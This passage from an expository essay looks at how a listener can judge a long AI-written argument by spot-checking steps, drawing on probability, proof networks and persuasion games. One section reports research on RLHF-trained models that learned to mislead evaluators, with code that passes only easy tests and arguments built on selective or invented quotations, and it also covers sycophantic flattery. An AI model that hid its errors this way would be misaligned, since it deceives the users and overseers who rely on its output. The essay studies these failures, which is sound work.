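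She may also check a wrong step without noticing the error. If she notices four out of five errors in the steps she checks, her chance of missing a lone error rises from 75 to 80 per cent. If there are four errors, her chance of missing them all rises from about 30 to about 40 per cent.

### Updating on a clean result

These figures give the chance of a clean result, assuming a certain number of errors. She needs the chance that the thirty unchecked steps are right, given a clean result, and that depends on how reliable she thought the source was beforehand.

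Suppose she has no idea what the error rate is and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior). Every number of wrong steps from 0 to 40 is then equally likely, so the chance that all 40 steps are right is 1/41. Similarly, the chance that the ten steps she checks are all right is 1/11. If all 40 are right, the ten she checks must be right. So by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that the other thirty are right after ten clean checks is 1/41 divided by 1/11, which is 11/41, or about 27 per cent. In general, if she checks k steps out of n and finds no error, the chance that the rest are right is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With ten clean checks in an argument of 4,000 steps, that chance is about 0.3 per cent.

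Suppose instead she knows that each of the source's steps has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all thirty unchecked steps are right is then 0.99³⁰, about 74 per cent.

The two listeners made the same check and got the same result. Their answers differ so much partly because one trusted the source far more to begin with, and partly because only the other could learn anything from the check. The table covers four listeners and includes what each should think if one of the ten steps had turned out wrong. The second listener is as hopeful as someone who started with no idea how reliable the source was and had already seen eight correct steps.

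| What the listener thinks of the source beforehand | Chance that the 30 unchecked steps are all right, before the check | After ten clean steps | After nine clean steps and one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error rate is as likely as any other | 3% | 27% | 7% |
| The error rate is probably low, 10% on average, but uncertain | 23% | 39% | 15% |
| The source is either careful (0.1% a step) or careless (10% a step), with equal chances | 51% | 73% | 7% |
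| The error rate is exactly 1% a step | 74% | 74% | 74% |

In the last row, nothing she finds in the ten steps affects her view of the other thirty. Most people would trust the other steps less if they found an error in the ten, which suggests that few hold such a firm view of a source's error rate. They would need a long record to justify one. A source with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 steps in a row right, so 300 checks without an error would only just rule out a rate that high at the usual 5 per cent level.

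Her 74 per cent therefore comes from the trust she already had in the source. Easwaran uses a lottery as a contrast. Someone who holds one ticket out of a million can be almost sure that it has lost, but she would be just as sure if it had won, because nothing she knows depends on the result of the draw. A good test gives a different result when the claim is false. Ten random checks test the whole argument in this way, but only weakly if it has just one or two errors.

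Checking helps a listener most when she thinks the source is either careful or careless but can't tell which. A careful source is nearly three times as likely as a careless one to have no errors in ten checked steps, so that result makes her much more confident that the source is careful. Someone using an unfamiliar AI system on an unfamiliar kind of question may well be in this position.

As in the last section, the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. If it has a 50% chance of being true in that case, her confidence in the conclusion rises from 0.51 to 0.63 in the first row, from 0.74 to 0.86 in the third, and from 0.83 to 0.87 in the fourth. The small gain in the fourth row comes only from the ten steps she verified herself.

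### Checkable steps are not a random sample

A listener who picks steps at random will often pick one she can't check. In practice she checks the steps she can, which tend to be lookups and sums, and leaves the steps that take expertise unexamined.

Suppose that 25 of the 40 steps are lookups and 15 are expert judgements, and that her ten clean checks are all lookups. If she had no idea of either error rate, and if skill at one kind of step is unrelated to skill at the other, the chance that the remaining 15 lookups are right is 11/26. The chance that the 15 judgements are right is still 1/16, as it was before she started. The chance that all 30 unchecked steps are right is therefore less than 3 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a truly random sample. A source that is careful with lookups is probably somewhat careful with judgements too, so the right figure would lie between the two,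 but she can't tell where from her sample.

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write eight proofs for three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. An automated search matched 16 of the 22 citations in the proofs to papers and could not settle the other six. On two of the questions it matched nine citations out of ten, yet all five proofs for those questions reached the wrong answer. Each of the eight proofs relied on at least one important claim that the model had not supported.

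In one proof, the model relied on the claim that two probability measures were equivalent, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, which was the point the question was testing, but the model's reasoning from it was correct. In another proof, the model used a real theorem in a setting where it does not apply. Someone who looked up the theorem would have found it and been reassured.

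Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to detect such claims automatically. Their program picked out sentences with phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", and a second model judged whether each sentence hid an unsupported claim that mattered. The second model confirmed five sentences, all of them real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the unsupported claim appeared without any such phrase.

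Eight proofs from a model that was not among the strongest of its time are weak evidence of how often current systems fail like this. When First Proof's organisers tested stronger models, they did find invented citations, which a listener can catch by looking them up. But if an argument's citations are sound and its errors lie elsewhere, checking every citation won't reveal them.

### Errors in clusters and steps that are missing

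One mistake can spoil several steps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI-written proofs, includes an example in which a model uses the wrong row of a table to calculate a probability. The expected value, covariance and correlation coefficient that it calculates afterwards are also wrong.

That makes four wrong steps. If the listener compares each result with the correct one, ten random checks should miss all four only 30 per cent of the time. If she instead checks whether each step follows from the steps before it, the last three will pass, because the model calculated them correctly from a wrong number. Only checking the step with the wrong row would reveal the error, and her chance of missing that step is 75 per cent again.

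Clusters also matter if she reads a continuous passage, as people usually do, instead of scattered steps. Suppose steps 16 to 19 are wrong and she reads ten steps in a row from a random starting point. Of the 31 possible passages, 18 contain none of the errors, so she misses them all 58 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as with scattered picks.

For the same average error rate, though, more arguments are free of errors when the errors are clustered. If a source gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong on average and its errors are independent, 67 per cent of its 40-step arguments have no errors. If the steps instead come in independent groups of four that are all right or all wrong, the figure is 90 per cent.

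Checking steps at random doesn't help find omissions, because a missing step can't be sampled. *AdvancedMathBench* has a category for proofs that leave out a necessary case, a boundary condition or a key derivation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe an example from one of the First Proof questions, in which a model had to smooth a surface that had corners. The model proved correctly that the surface could be smoothed near each corner, but never checked that these local repairs fitted together where they overlapped. The mathematician who set the question remarked that such a gap is especially treacherous because the proof looks complete. If there is a 74 per cent chance that the unchecked steps are right and a 20 per cent chance that the argument omits something essential, the chance that the argument works is 59 per cent.

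### Hume and the accumulation of small risks

Even a tiny, known error rate becomes a problem if the argument is long enough. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume raised a similar worry in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online). He grants that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but people apply them with fallible minds. They must therefore consider how often their reasoning has misled them before, and "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He adds that the probability depends partly on how simple or intricate the question is. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, summarises Hume's example of a mathematician who gradually grows more confident in a proof as he double-checks it, asks his peers and sees how others receive it in print.

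Viteri and DeDeo (2020) calculate in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* that if each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. If the chance is one in a hundred, it takes only 69 steps. Mathematicians trust many proofs much longer than that.

Hume went further, arguing that a person who judges how reliable her reasoning is may be wrong about that too, so she must correct that judgement with another, and so on. According to *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, he appears to argue that this leads to "a continual diminution, and at last a total extinction of belief", while observing that people do keep some belief. Nelson (2024), in *Hume's "Of scepticism with regard to reason" and the Degeneration of Knowledge*, finds the opening argument compelling for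 knowledge by demonstration but reports that commentators disagree about whether it extends further.

The endless reduction doesn't seem to follow. Doubting an estimate means thinking the true figure might be higher or lower, so doubt need not reduce the estimate. In the 40-step example, it can raise it. After ten clean steps, the listener who began with no idea of the error rate should expect it to be 1/12. If she treated that rate as exact, she would put the chance that all thirty unchecked steps are correct at (11/12)³⁰, or about 7 per cent. Her actual figure is 27 per cent, because she isn't sure of the rate, and if it is very low, all thirty steps are likely to be correct.

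This answers only Hume's second argument. The errors in a long chain still accumulate.

### Proofs as networks

Viteri and DeDeo reply that proofs are seldom single chains of steps. A mathematician may use the same lemma in several places or reach a claim by more than one route. An earlier version of their paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), gives formulas for the simplest case. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a single line of 40 steps has a 33 per cent chance of containing an error. If the same 40 steps form two independent lines of 20, each of which proves the conclusion on its own, the chance that both contain an error is about 3 per cent.

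They also think that support runs backwards, from a claim to the claims it depends on. They call this abduction. If a long calculation ends in a result that everyone already knows is right, that is a reason to think the calculation was sound, and an absurd result is a reason to look for a mistake.

The model treats a proof as a network, with a node for each claim and a link wherever one claim depends on another. A simulated reader first marks each claim true or false, with true more likely (a 75 per cent chance in the plotted examples). The program then goes through the claims in random order, about ten times each, and compares each one with its neighbours, which are the claims it rests on and the claims that rest on it. If most neighbours have the opposite mark, the program changes the claim's mark. If they are evenly split, it changes the mark half the time. If most neighbours agree with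 the claim, it still changes the mark occasionally. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that happens one time in a hundred when the agreeing neighbours outnumber the others by one, and about one time in ten thousand when they outnumber them by two. The reader's belief in a claim is the share of the time that it is marked true.

Along any single path in the network, one claim's influence on another fades with distance. But the number of paths between them can grow with distance, and in some networks it grows fast enough to make up for the fading. Below a certain error rate, agreement then spreads through the whole proof, and belief jumps from doubt to near certainty, a change physicists call a phase transition. In the networks that Viteri and DeDeo studied, the jump came at an error rate of very roughly 10 per cent. It cannot happen in a simple chain, which has only one path between any two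 claims.

The data are 48 proofs written in Coq, a program that checks proofs in a formal language, and five networks built by hand from ordinary mathematical texts. Most of the Coq networks have more than 10,000 claims, because Coq proofs include steps that a human author would skip. The Coq version of Euclid's *Elements* has nearly 400 steps for each numbered claim in the original. The table compares a plain chain with the belief the simulated reader reached, both at an error rate of 1 per cent a step.

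| Proof | Claims in the network | Chance that a plain chain of this length has no error | Simulated reader's belief in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's *Elements*, from the original text | 475 | Under 1% | Over 99.9% |
| Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |
| A 2015 journal article in algebra | 61 | 54% | 95.1% |
| The four-colour theorem on maps, in Coq | 12,407 | Practically nil | 98.9% |
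| A method for finding common divisors, in Coq | 10,792 | Practically nil | 93.2% |

The reader's belief was above 99 per cent for most of the 48 Coq proofs. It was lower for Wiles's proof than for Euclid's, partly because Wiles wrote for specialists and did not mention every use of a common lemma, so the network had fewer links.

The first percentage column shows the chance that an argument contains no error, while the second shows how strongly a simulated reader believes its conclusion. Viteri and DeDeo say they are modelling how people come to believe proofs, not how they should. The rule lets a claim gain credibility when only one of the two premises it needs looks true, and it lets a conclusion support the steps meant to establish it. They acknowledge that, without further qualification, this would beg the question as a method of argument.

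The jump also depends on where the reader starts. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a reader who thinks any given claim 90 per cent likely ends up about 99 per cent sure of it. A reader who starts near 50 per cent can get stuck treating whole regions of the proof as false, because disbelief spreads from claim to claim as easily as belief does. The network therefore amplifies the reader's initial leaning. If the reader leans towards an argument because it is well written, the added confidence is not evidence that the argument is right.

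Too much confidence in either deductive or backward reasoning can also weaken belief in a theorem, an effect that Viteri and DeDeo call the abductive paradox. If a reader is 90 per cent confident in each deductive step of the four-colour theorem's proof, raising their confidence in backward reasoning to about 99 per cent strengthens their belief in the theorem. Raising it to 99.99 per cent weakens that belief again, because any doubt about the conclusion then spreads back through the proof and the axioms can't offset it.

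The most serious gap is that their collection contains no invalid proofs. They concede that a theorem with an error in its logic might still have many plausible consequences, so mathematicians might come to believe it just as explosively. Newer and larger data would not fill this gap. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) analyses a large library of formal mathematics in far more detail, but a machine has certified every dependency in that library too.

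Their work still suggests a better way for a listener to choose her ten checks than at random. Proofs fall into modules, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. Viteri and DeDeo expect that experts can usually repair an error in the middle of a module, and that the errors that bring down a whole proof are more likely to lie at bottlenecks, where two modules meet in a single claim. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about strategy. A misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but if the proof has a clear plan for its main difficulties, somebody can probably correct the sign and keep the plan. A listener who can find and check a bottleneck should do that first. In the patient's argument about replacing medicine B with C, the bottleneck is probably the claim that C works as well as B, which she can't check.

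### When a few random checks are enough

In some parts of mathematics, a few random checks can settle a question about a huge object. One example is the Miller–Rabin test, the random test for primes from the last section. According to Easwaran, Miller found the relation between numbers that the test uses in 1976, and Rabin made the test useful in 1980 by proving that a composite number (one that isn't prime) passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4.

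Ten random checks miss the lone error in a 40-step argument three times out of four, but a composite number passes ten rounds of this test with a probability of at most 1/4¹⁰, less than one in a million, because most of the possible checks in each round would reveal that it is composite. A randomly chosen number of about 300 digits has odds of about 690 to 1 against being prime. If it passes all ten rounds, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that it is composite is no more than about 1 in 1,500, and after fifteen rounds it is less than one in a million. Easwaran points out that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds. If the odds against the number being prime had been a million times longer, ten more rounds would have made up for it.

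This doesn't follow from the random picking alone. Easwaran mentions a simpler, related test that fails for certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. A Carmichael number passes that test for every pick that shares no factor with it, which is almost every pick if its factors are all large. Someone could run the simpler test on such a number a thousand times without finding out that it is composite. Miller–Rabin is trustworthy because Rabin proved that no composite number passes it for almost every pick.

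Computer scientists have found a way to give written proofs a similar property. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written in a special error-correcting format. A reader can become confident that such a proof is valid by reading only 10 or 20 bits (zeros and ones), chosen at random but in a correlated way. The PCP theorem states that anyone with a proof in a standard formal system can convert it into this format in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. According to *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, an account of the 2002 Nevanlinna Prize winner, the checker always accepts correct statements, almost never accepts incorrect ones, and finishes quickly.

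The 40-step argument can illustrate how an encoding spreads an error. Suppose each sound step is marked 0 and each faulty one 1. A coin toss for each step decides whether to include it in a selection, and the checker asks whether the number of faulty steps in the selection is odd. If all 40 steps are sound, the answer is always no. If even one is faulty, the answer is yes half the time, because the coin for that step decides whether the total is odd or even. Asking ten such questions, with new coin tosses each time, leaves a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a lone error.

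Answering these questions requires already knowing which steps are faulty, so this is not yet a method of checking. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the author writes down the answers to many similar questions about the proof, and the reader uses a few bits to test both the answers and their consistency with one another. A list of answers for every possible selection from 40 steps would have about a trillion entries. Much of the difficulty in proving the PCP theorem is getting the same effect with a text of manageable length.

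An ordinary argument has no such encoding. A false sentence about the bleeding risk of two medicines leaves the sentences around it unchanged, so a reader finds the error only if she reads that sentence and knows enough to doubt it. She can't have the argument converted either, because the conversion starts from a complete formal proof. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, notes that mathematicians usually don't write out the formal derivations behind their proofs. He argues that these derivations are so long that, in the present state of knowledge, they cannot add to anyone's confidence in a theorem. The Coq proofs that Viteri and DeDeo used suggest that his claim is too general, but most published proofs still have no formal version. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022) favours the view that turning an informal proof into a formal one is creative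 rather than routine. If so, an error can enter during the translation, where the encoding offers no protection.

Even a perfect encoding would guarantee only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Practical arguments also depend on premises about the world, such as how well a medicine works in people with weak kidneys. If the assistant reasons correctly from a false premise, a reader who samples the encoded reasoning will find no errors.

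## What if the speaker can foresee or choose what gets checked?

The listener who checked ten of the forty steps assumed that the source's errors could be anywhere. That's reasonable if the source makes honest mistakes, but not if he wants her to accept the conclusion and can predict which steps she will check. Someone who wanted the patient to switch from medicine B to medicine C could misstate her kidney result or exaggerate the risk of bleeding. She has the laboratory's letter but no way to look up the bleeding risk, so he would report the kidney result correctly. It would match the letter whether or not his argument was sound, so checking it wouldn't help her tell which was the case.

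Economists study such exchanges as games between a speaker who knows the facts and a listener who can verify only some of them.

### Two facts and one check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe a speaker who knows two facts and wants a listener to grant a request whatever those facts are. The listener wants to grant it only if the facts together justify it, and she can check just one. For example, an employer wants to hire an applicant if he did well on average in his last two jobs, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers. She can't punish lies, so she should expect him to claim he deserves the job whether or not he does. She needs the rule for what to check and when to accept that leads to the fewest mistakes.

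Suppose the two facts are independent numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the listener should accept when they add up to at least 1. If she ignores what the speaker says, she can do no better than check one number, say the first, and accept if it is at least 1/2. She will be wrong a quarter of the time. For example, she will wrongly accept a speaker with 0.7 and 0.1 and wrongly reject one with 0.4 and 0.9.

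Suppose she now lets the speaker choose which number she checks, but still requires it to be at least 1/2. She no longer rejects anyone who deserves acceptance, because every such speaker has at least one number that high. But she accepts three-quarters of all speakers when only half deserve it, so she is still wrong a quarter of the time.

She has to require a number of at least z, with z above 1/2. She then wrongly rejects deserving speakers whose numbers are both below z, who make up (2z − 1)²/2 of all speakers. She also wrongly accepts undeserving speakers with one number of at least z, who make up (1 − z)². Her total error is smallest at z = 2/3, where she errs in 1/18 + 2/18 = 1/6 of cases.

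Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. For example, she should accept a speaker whose numbers are 0.6 and 0.6, but reject one with 0.6 and 0.2 and one with 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the deserving speaker sends the message that works best for him. If she rejects him, she makes a mistake. If she accepts him after checking the first number, the speaker with 0.6 and 0.2 could have sent the same message and passed. If she accepts him after checking the second, the speaker with 0.2 and 0.6 could have done so. Her chances of a mistake with the three speakers therefore add up to at least 1. Non-overlapping trios like this cover half of all possible pairs of numbers, so she must err at least a sixth of the time.

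They also work through a coarser case, in which each value is a whole number from 1 to 5 and accepting is right when the sum is at least 7. The best rule is to ask the speaker to show a 5. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

| Rule | Share of mistakes, numbers between 0 and 1 | Share of mistakes, whole numbers from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the same value, with the best threshold for that | 25% | 24% |
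| Ask for both values, check one at random, accept if it matches the claim | 25% | 28% |
| Let the speaker choose the value, and ask for at least 2/3, or for a 5 | 17% | 20% |

Random checks do worst or joint worst here, because an undeserving speaker can nearly always state one value truthfully, inflate the other and pass half the time. They do better in other cases. Suppose a request is justified if at least two of three conditions hold, and each has an even chance of holding. The best rule without randomness gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the speaker names two conditions and the listener checks one of them at random, the listener is wrong three times in sixteen.

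In any problem with two facts and one check, the listener can keep her mistakes to a third of cases or fewer. She can either reject everybody, and err only on speakers who deserve acceptance, or check one claim at random, and err on at most half of the rest. At least one of these error rates is always a third or lower.

### When the argument needs every step

A sum of numbers is a fair model of a decision with considerations for and against it. But an argument that needs all its steps fails if any of them is false. Suppose such an argument has two steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being true. The speaker knows which steps are true, and the listener wants to accept the argument only if both are.

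If the listener accepts the argument without checking, she errs 19 per cent of the time. If she asks the speaker to prove one step of his choice, he can do it unless both steps are false, so she errs 18 per cent of the time. If she picks the step to check by tossing a coin, she errs 9 per cent of the time, because she catches half of the arguments with one false step and all of those with two.

She would also err 9 per cent of the time if she always checked the same step and the speaker couldn't change which one was false. Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker can't, since the facts are settled before he speaks. But the author of an argument often can, like the speaker who left the patient's kidney result alone. Against an author like that, a predictable check is hardly better than one he chooses himself. The difference between predictable and random checks is greater in longer arguments. If he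 knows which ten of forty steps she will check, he can make the other thirty false, whereas ten random checks would almost certainly expose him.

### One check that reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that a single check can sometimes reveal all the speaker knows. For example, a firm wants to know how good a job candidate is at mathematics and at coding but can test only one. His salary will depend on the firm's estimate of the sum of his two skills. The firm lets him choose the probability of each test and assumes that he makes the probabilities proportional to his skills.

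Suppose his skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. If he is honest, he asks for a 3/4 chance of being tested in mathematics and a 1/4 chance of being tested in coding. Whichever test he takes, the firm sees one score, works out the other from the 3-to-1 odds he asked for, and arrives at a total of 0.8. If he pretends to be equally good at both, he asks for even odds. Half the time the firm sees 0.6 and credits him with 1.2, and half the time it sees 0.2 and credits him with 0.4. His average is still 0.8, so he gains nothing by lying, and if he dislikes risk he is worse off. The same method works for any number of skills with only one test.

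Testing only one skill works because the firm checks each claim with a probability proportional to its size. It fails when the skills are valuable only in combination. Suppose the salary depends on the lower of the two. A candidate with 1 and 0 would like to claim 1 and 1, and the firm can deter him only by always testing the second skill. But to deter a candidate with 0 and 1, it would always have to test the first. Carroll and Egorov prove that, with two skills, the firm can fully learn both exactly when no candidate's reward for both skills exceeds the sum of the rewards he would get for each one alone.

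An argument that needs both its steps fails this condition as badly as possible. The speaker gets nothing for admitting that only one step is true, so he loses nothing by lying about the other. An argument that gives several separate reasons, each adding some support, is closer to the salary that depends on the sum. The listener should then be most likely to check the reasons the speaker puts most weight on. The patient's eight steps include few such reasons. Most of the case for C depends on the claims that it works as well as B and doesn't interact with A.

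### A speaker who recommends what to check

If an assistant ends its answer by telling the patient she can confirm the kidney result in the laboratory's letter, it has steered her check. Ball and Gao (2025) analyse this kind of steering in *Checking Cheap Talk*, using a seller and a buyer. A product has several features, each good or bad. The seller knows them all and always wants a sale, and the buyer can inspect one before deciding. If she couldn't inspect anything, his recommendations would have no effect, because he would make the same ones for any product. When she can inspect a feature, he can truthfully tell her which are best, and she may have reason to look at one of those.

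In their numerical example, a product has four features. The number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and each is worth 1 to the buyer. If she inspects a feature at random, it is good half the time. If the seller points to the best one, it is good 80 per cent of the time, since only a product with no good features fails. When the inspected feature is good, the product is worth 3 on average if she chose the feature at random but only 2.5 if the seller chose it, so a buyer who ignored who had chosen it would overpay.

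At a price of 5/3, a buyer who remembers does equally well whether she follows the seller's recommendation or inspects a feature at random, although the seller makes 60 per cent more sales when she follows it. At lower prices, following it benefits her too. At higher prices, she would do better to inspect a feature he hadn't recommended, so the arrangement fails unless he recommends a larger set of features and she inspects one of them at random. Ball and Gao find similar patterns when the buyer can make several checks.

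Steering therefore doesn't have to harm a listener who allows for it. She can treat a successful check that the speaker suggested as weaker evidence than a check the speaker didn't influence. How much weaker depends on how many good features a bad product would have. For an AI's argument, she would have to guess how many correct steps a bad argument would have.

### The game in a laboratory

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play Glazer and Rubinstein's game for money. In each of 30 rounds, a speaker received two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The listener saw one card and then accepted or rejected the hand. She earned a point if she accepted a good hand or rejected a bad one, and the speaker earned a point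 whenever the listener accepted. The listener chose which card to see in half of the sessions, and the speaker chose in the other half.

In theory, the listener does equally well whether she or the speaker chooses the card, if she accepts only when the speaker has a card of 7 or more. The students' results were close to that. Listeners decided correctly 78.2 per cent of the time when they chose the card and 76.7 per cent when the speaker did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ideal rule would have been right about 81 per cent of the time on the hands dealt.

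The averages were similar, but listeners made different mistakes depending on who chose the card. Speakers who had the choice showed their higher card 96 per cent of the time. Listeners accepted 68 per cent of the bad hands that contained a card of 7 or more when the speaker chose, but only 44 per cent when the listener chose. Listeners who chose the card were more likely to accept bad hands with no such card (23 per cent against 14), because they tended to believe the rest of what the speaker said after seeing that a claim about a middling card was true.

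Speakers with a bad hand admitted it only about a fifth of the time. When a speaker claimed a good hand, listeners who chose for themselves checked the higher of his two claims about 65 per cent of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculate that listeners should almost always have checked the higher one. Against these speakers, a listener would have been right 84.8 per cent of the time by checking the higher claim and accepting only if the speaker claimed a good hand and the checked claim was both true and 7 or more. A listener who checked a claim at random and accepted whenever it was true would have been right 79.2 per cent of the time.

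These figures are encouraging for a listener who lets the speaker choose, but they come from a game in which the sum of the cards matters. If both cards had to be high, a speaker with one high card could always show it, and the listeners would probably have lost more by giving up the choice.

### Does training on approval produce such speakers?

An AI system could behave like these speakers without intending anything. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model to score well with it. If the raters don't notice a certain kind of error, training does nothing to remove it. And if hiding errors makes an output more convincing, training favours outputs that hide them.

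Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models, one of which wrote computer programs. In a pilot study, the students who judged the programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model was trained, though barely more of the programs were correct, and their rate of wrong judgements rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The trained model produced partly wrong programs that passed every test the students wrote, and it made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

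The other model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. The experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general human preferences. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the specialised reward model and 9.4 with the general one, again with hardly any gain in correctness. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers: the share rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the specialised model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the general one. Some of the arguments relied on selective or invented quotations.

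The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passages had been cut so short in training that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model could therefore hardly learn to be right, and the reward model could respond only to how an argument sounded. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full text for both, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer language model but used the shortened passages and a reward model that never saw the text, accuracy ended little better than guessing but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall while the reward rose.

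This undercuts the claim that ordinary training produced the effect. It doesn't settle how people would judge the corrected model, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and reran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming experiment, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test whether this explained the result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

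Their correction also bears on partial checking. The original reward model was like a judge who hears an argument but can't check any of it against the source text. Once the reward model could see that text, training for approval made the answers more accurate. What the judge can check seems to matter at least as much as the model's aim of pleasing the judge. A developer would therefore expect approval to go wrong mainly on the steps that raters can't verify, which is where a lay listener most needs help.

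Training can also pick up the raters' biases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update flattered users excessively.

Using AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted faults in answers and had models rewrite the answers with or without a user's feedback. The rewrites made without feedback fixed the planted fault less often, but AI judges still preferred them, and did so consistently when the larger of the two models did the rewriting.

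These results support the mechanism, but a listener would need to know how often a current system's argument is right in the steps she can check and wrong in the ones she can't, and none of the results measures that.

### Checks that miss errors and rules that people don't keep

In each of the economic models, the listener sees the checked fact perfectly. Real checks are much less accurate. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts reviewed the system's ratings, including some that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors and 55 per cent of the largest.

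If the listener with the two-step argument checks a random step with this accuracy and accepts unless she finds a fault, she rejects some sound arguments and accepts most of the unsound ones. She errs about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when she accepts without checking. Even after finding a fault, she should think it about 60 per cent likely that both steps are true, because false alarms on sound arguments outnumber real discoveries. Grading videos takes judgement, and someone comparing a figure with a letter would be far more accurate. But a strategic speaker would get the steps that are easy to check accurately right.

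Small inaccuracies do less damage under some rules for judging claims than under others. Carroll and Egorov report that when test scores are slightly noisy, a firm can still learn almost everything if it uses the ratio to infer one skill from the other. A firm can't do this if it treats any mismatch between claim and score as proof that the candidate is worthless, because noise will often make honest candidates' scores differ from their claims.

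The models also usually assume that the listener fixes a rule in advance and keeps to it. A listener who asks for 2/3 has to turn away a speaker whose best number is 0.65, even if he seems sincere. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that their best rule can survive without this commitment, but only if speakers lie in the right proportions to make the listener want to follow it. Burdea and colleagues illustrate this with the cards. If everyone with a 7 and a low card lied just enough to reach 11, a claim of 7 and 4 could come from a hand of 7 and 4, 7 and 3, 7 and 2, or 7 and 1. Only the first is good, so the listener should reject the claim even after seeing the 7. Nothing ensures that real speakers will lie in the right proportions, and the game has other stable outcomes in which the listener does worse.

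A person reading an AI's argument usually has no rule for checking it. She checks what is easy, stops when she is tired, and may forgive an error she would have called decisive beforehand. She also doesn't know what the system's training rewarded, whereas Carroll and Egorov's firm must know exactly how the candidate's salary depends on its beliefs to infer anything from his odds. A developer can keep to a rule more easily, because a program can pick the checks. For each problem, Wen and colleagues used the same two tests, the easiest ones, on every attempt. If a program had drawn two of the available tests at random each time, a model that had learned to pass only the easy ones would have lost reward.

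## Should a listener's own check count against a source that knows far more?

In the games of the last section, the speaker wanted the listener to accept his conclusion whether or not it was true. An AI may have no such aim and know the subject far better than she does. Suppose the assistant tells the patient who takes medicines A and B that her kidney result, 41, is below the limit. She checks the leaflet and reads that the limit is 30. The assistant may be wrong, but she may have found the paragraph for a different strength of tablet, and she misreads leaflets more often than the assistant does. She has to decide whether to count the mismatch against the assistant or set it aside.

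### Replacing one's own reasons

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known argument for setting aside the listener's own check. Her paper *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) explains that she wanted to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that the ultimate authority over the self is the self. Her central claim, the preemption thesis, is that an authority's belief gives the listener a reason that replaces her other reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. If the authority had believed the opposite, the listener would have had reason to believe the opposite. Baril's review, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, traces the thesis to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The listener may treat a source as an authority if she conscientiously judges that following it will give her beliefs that survive her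 later reflection better than those she would reach alone. Thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities on this definition, so an AI could too.

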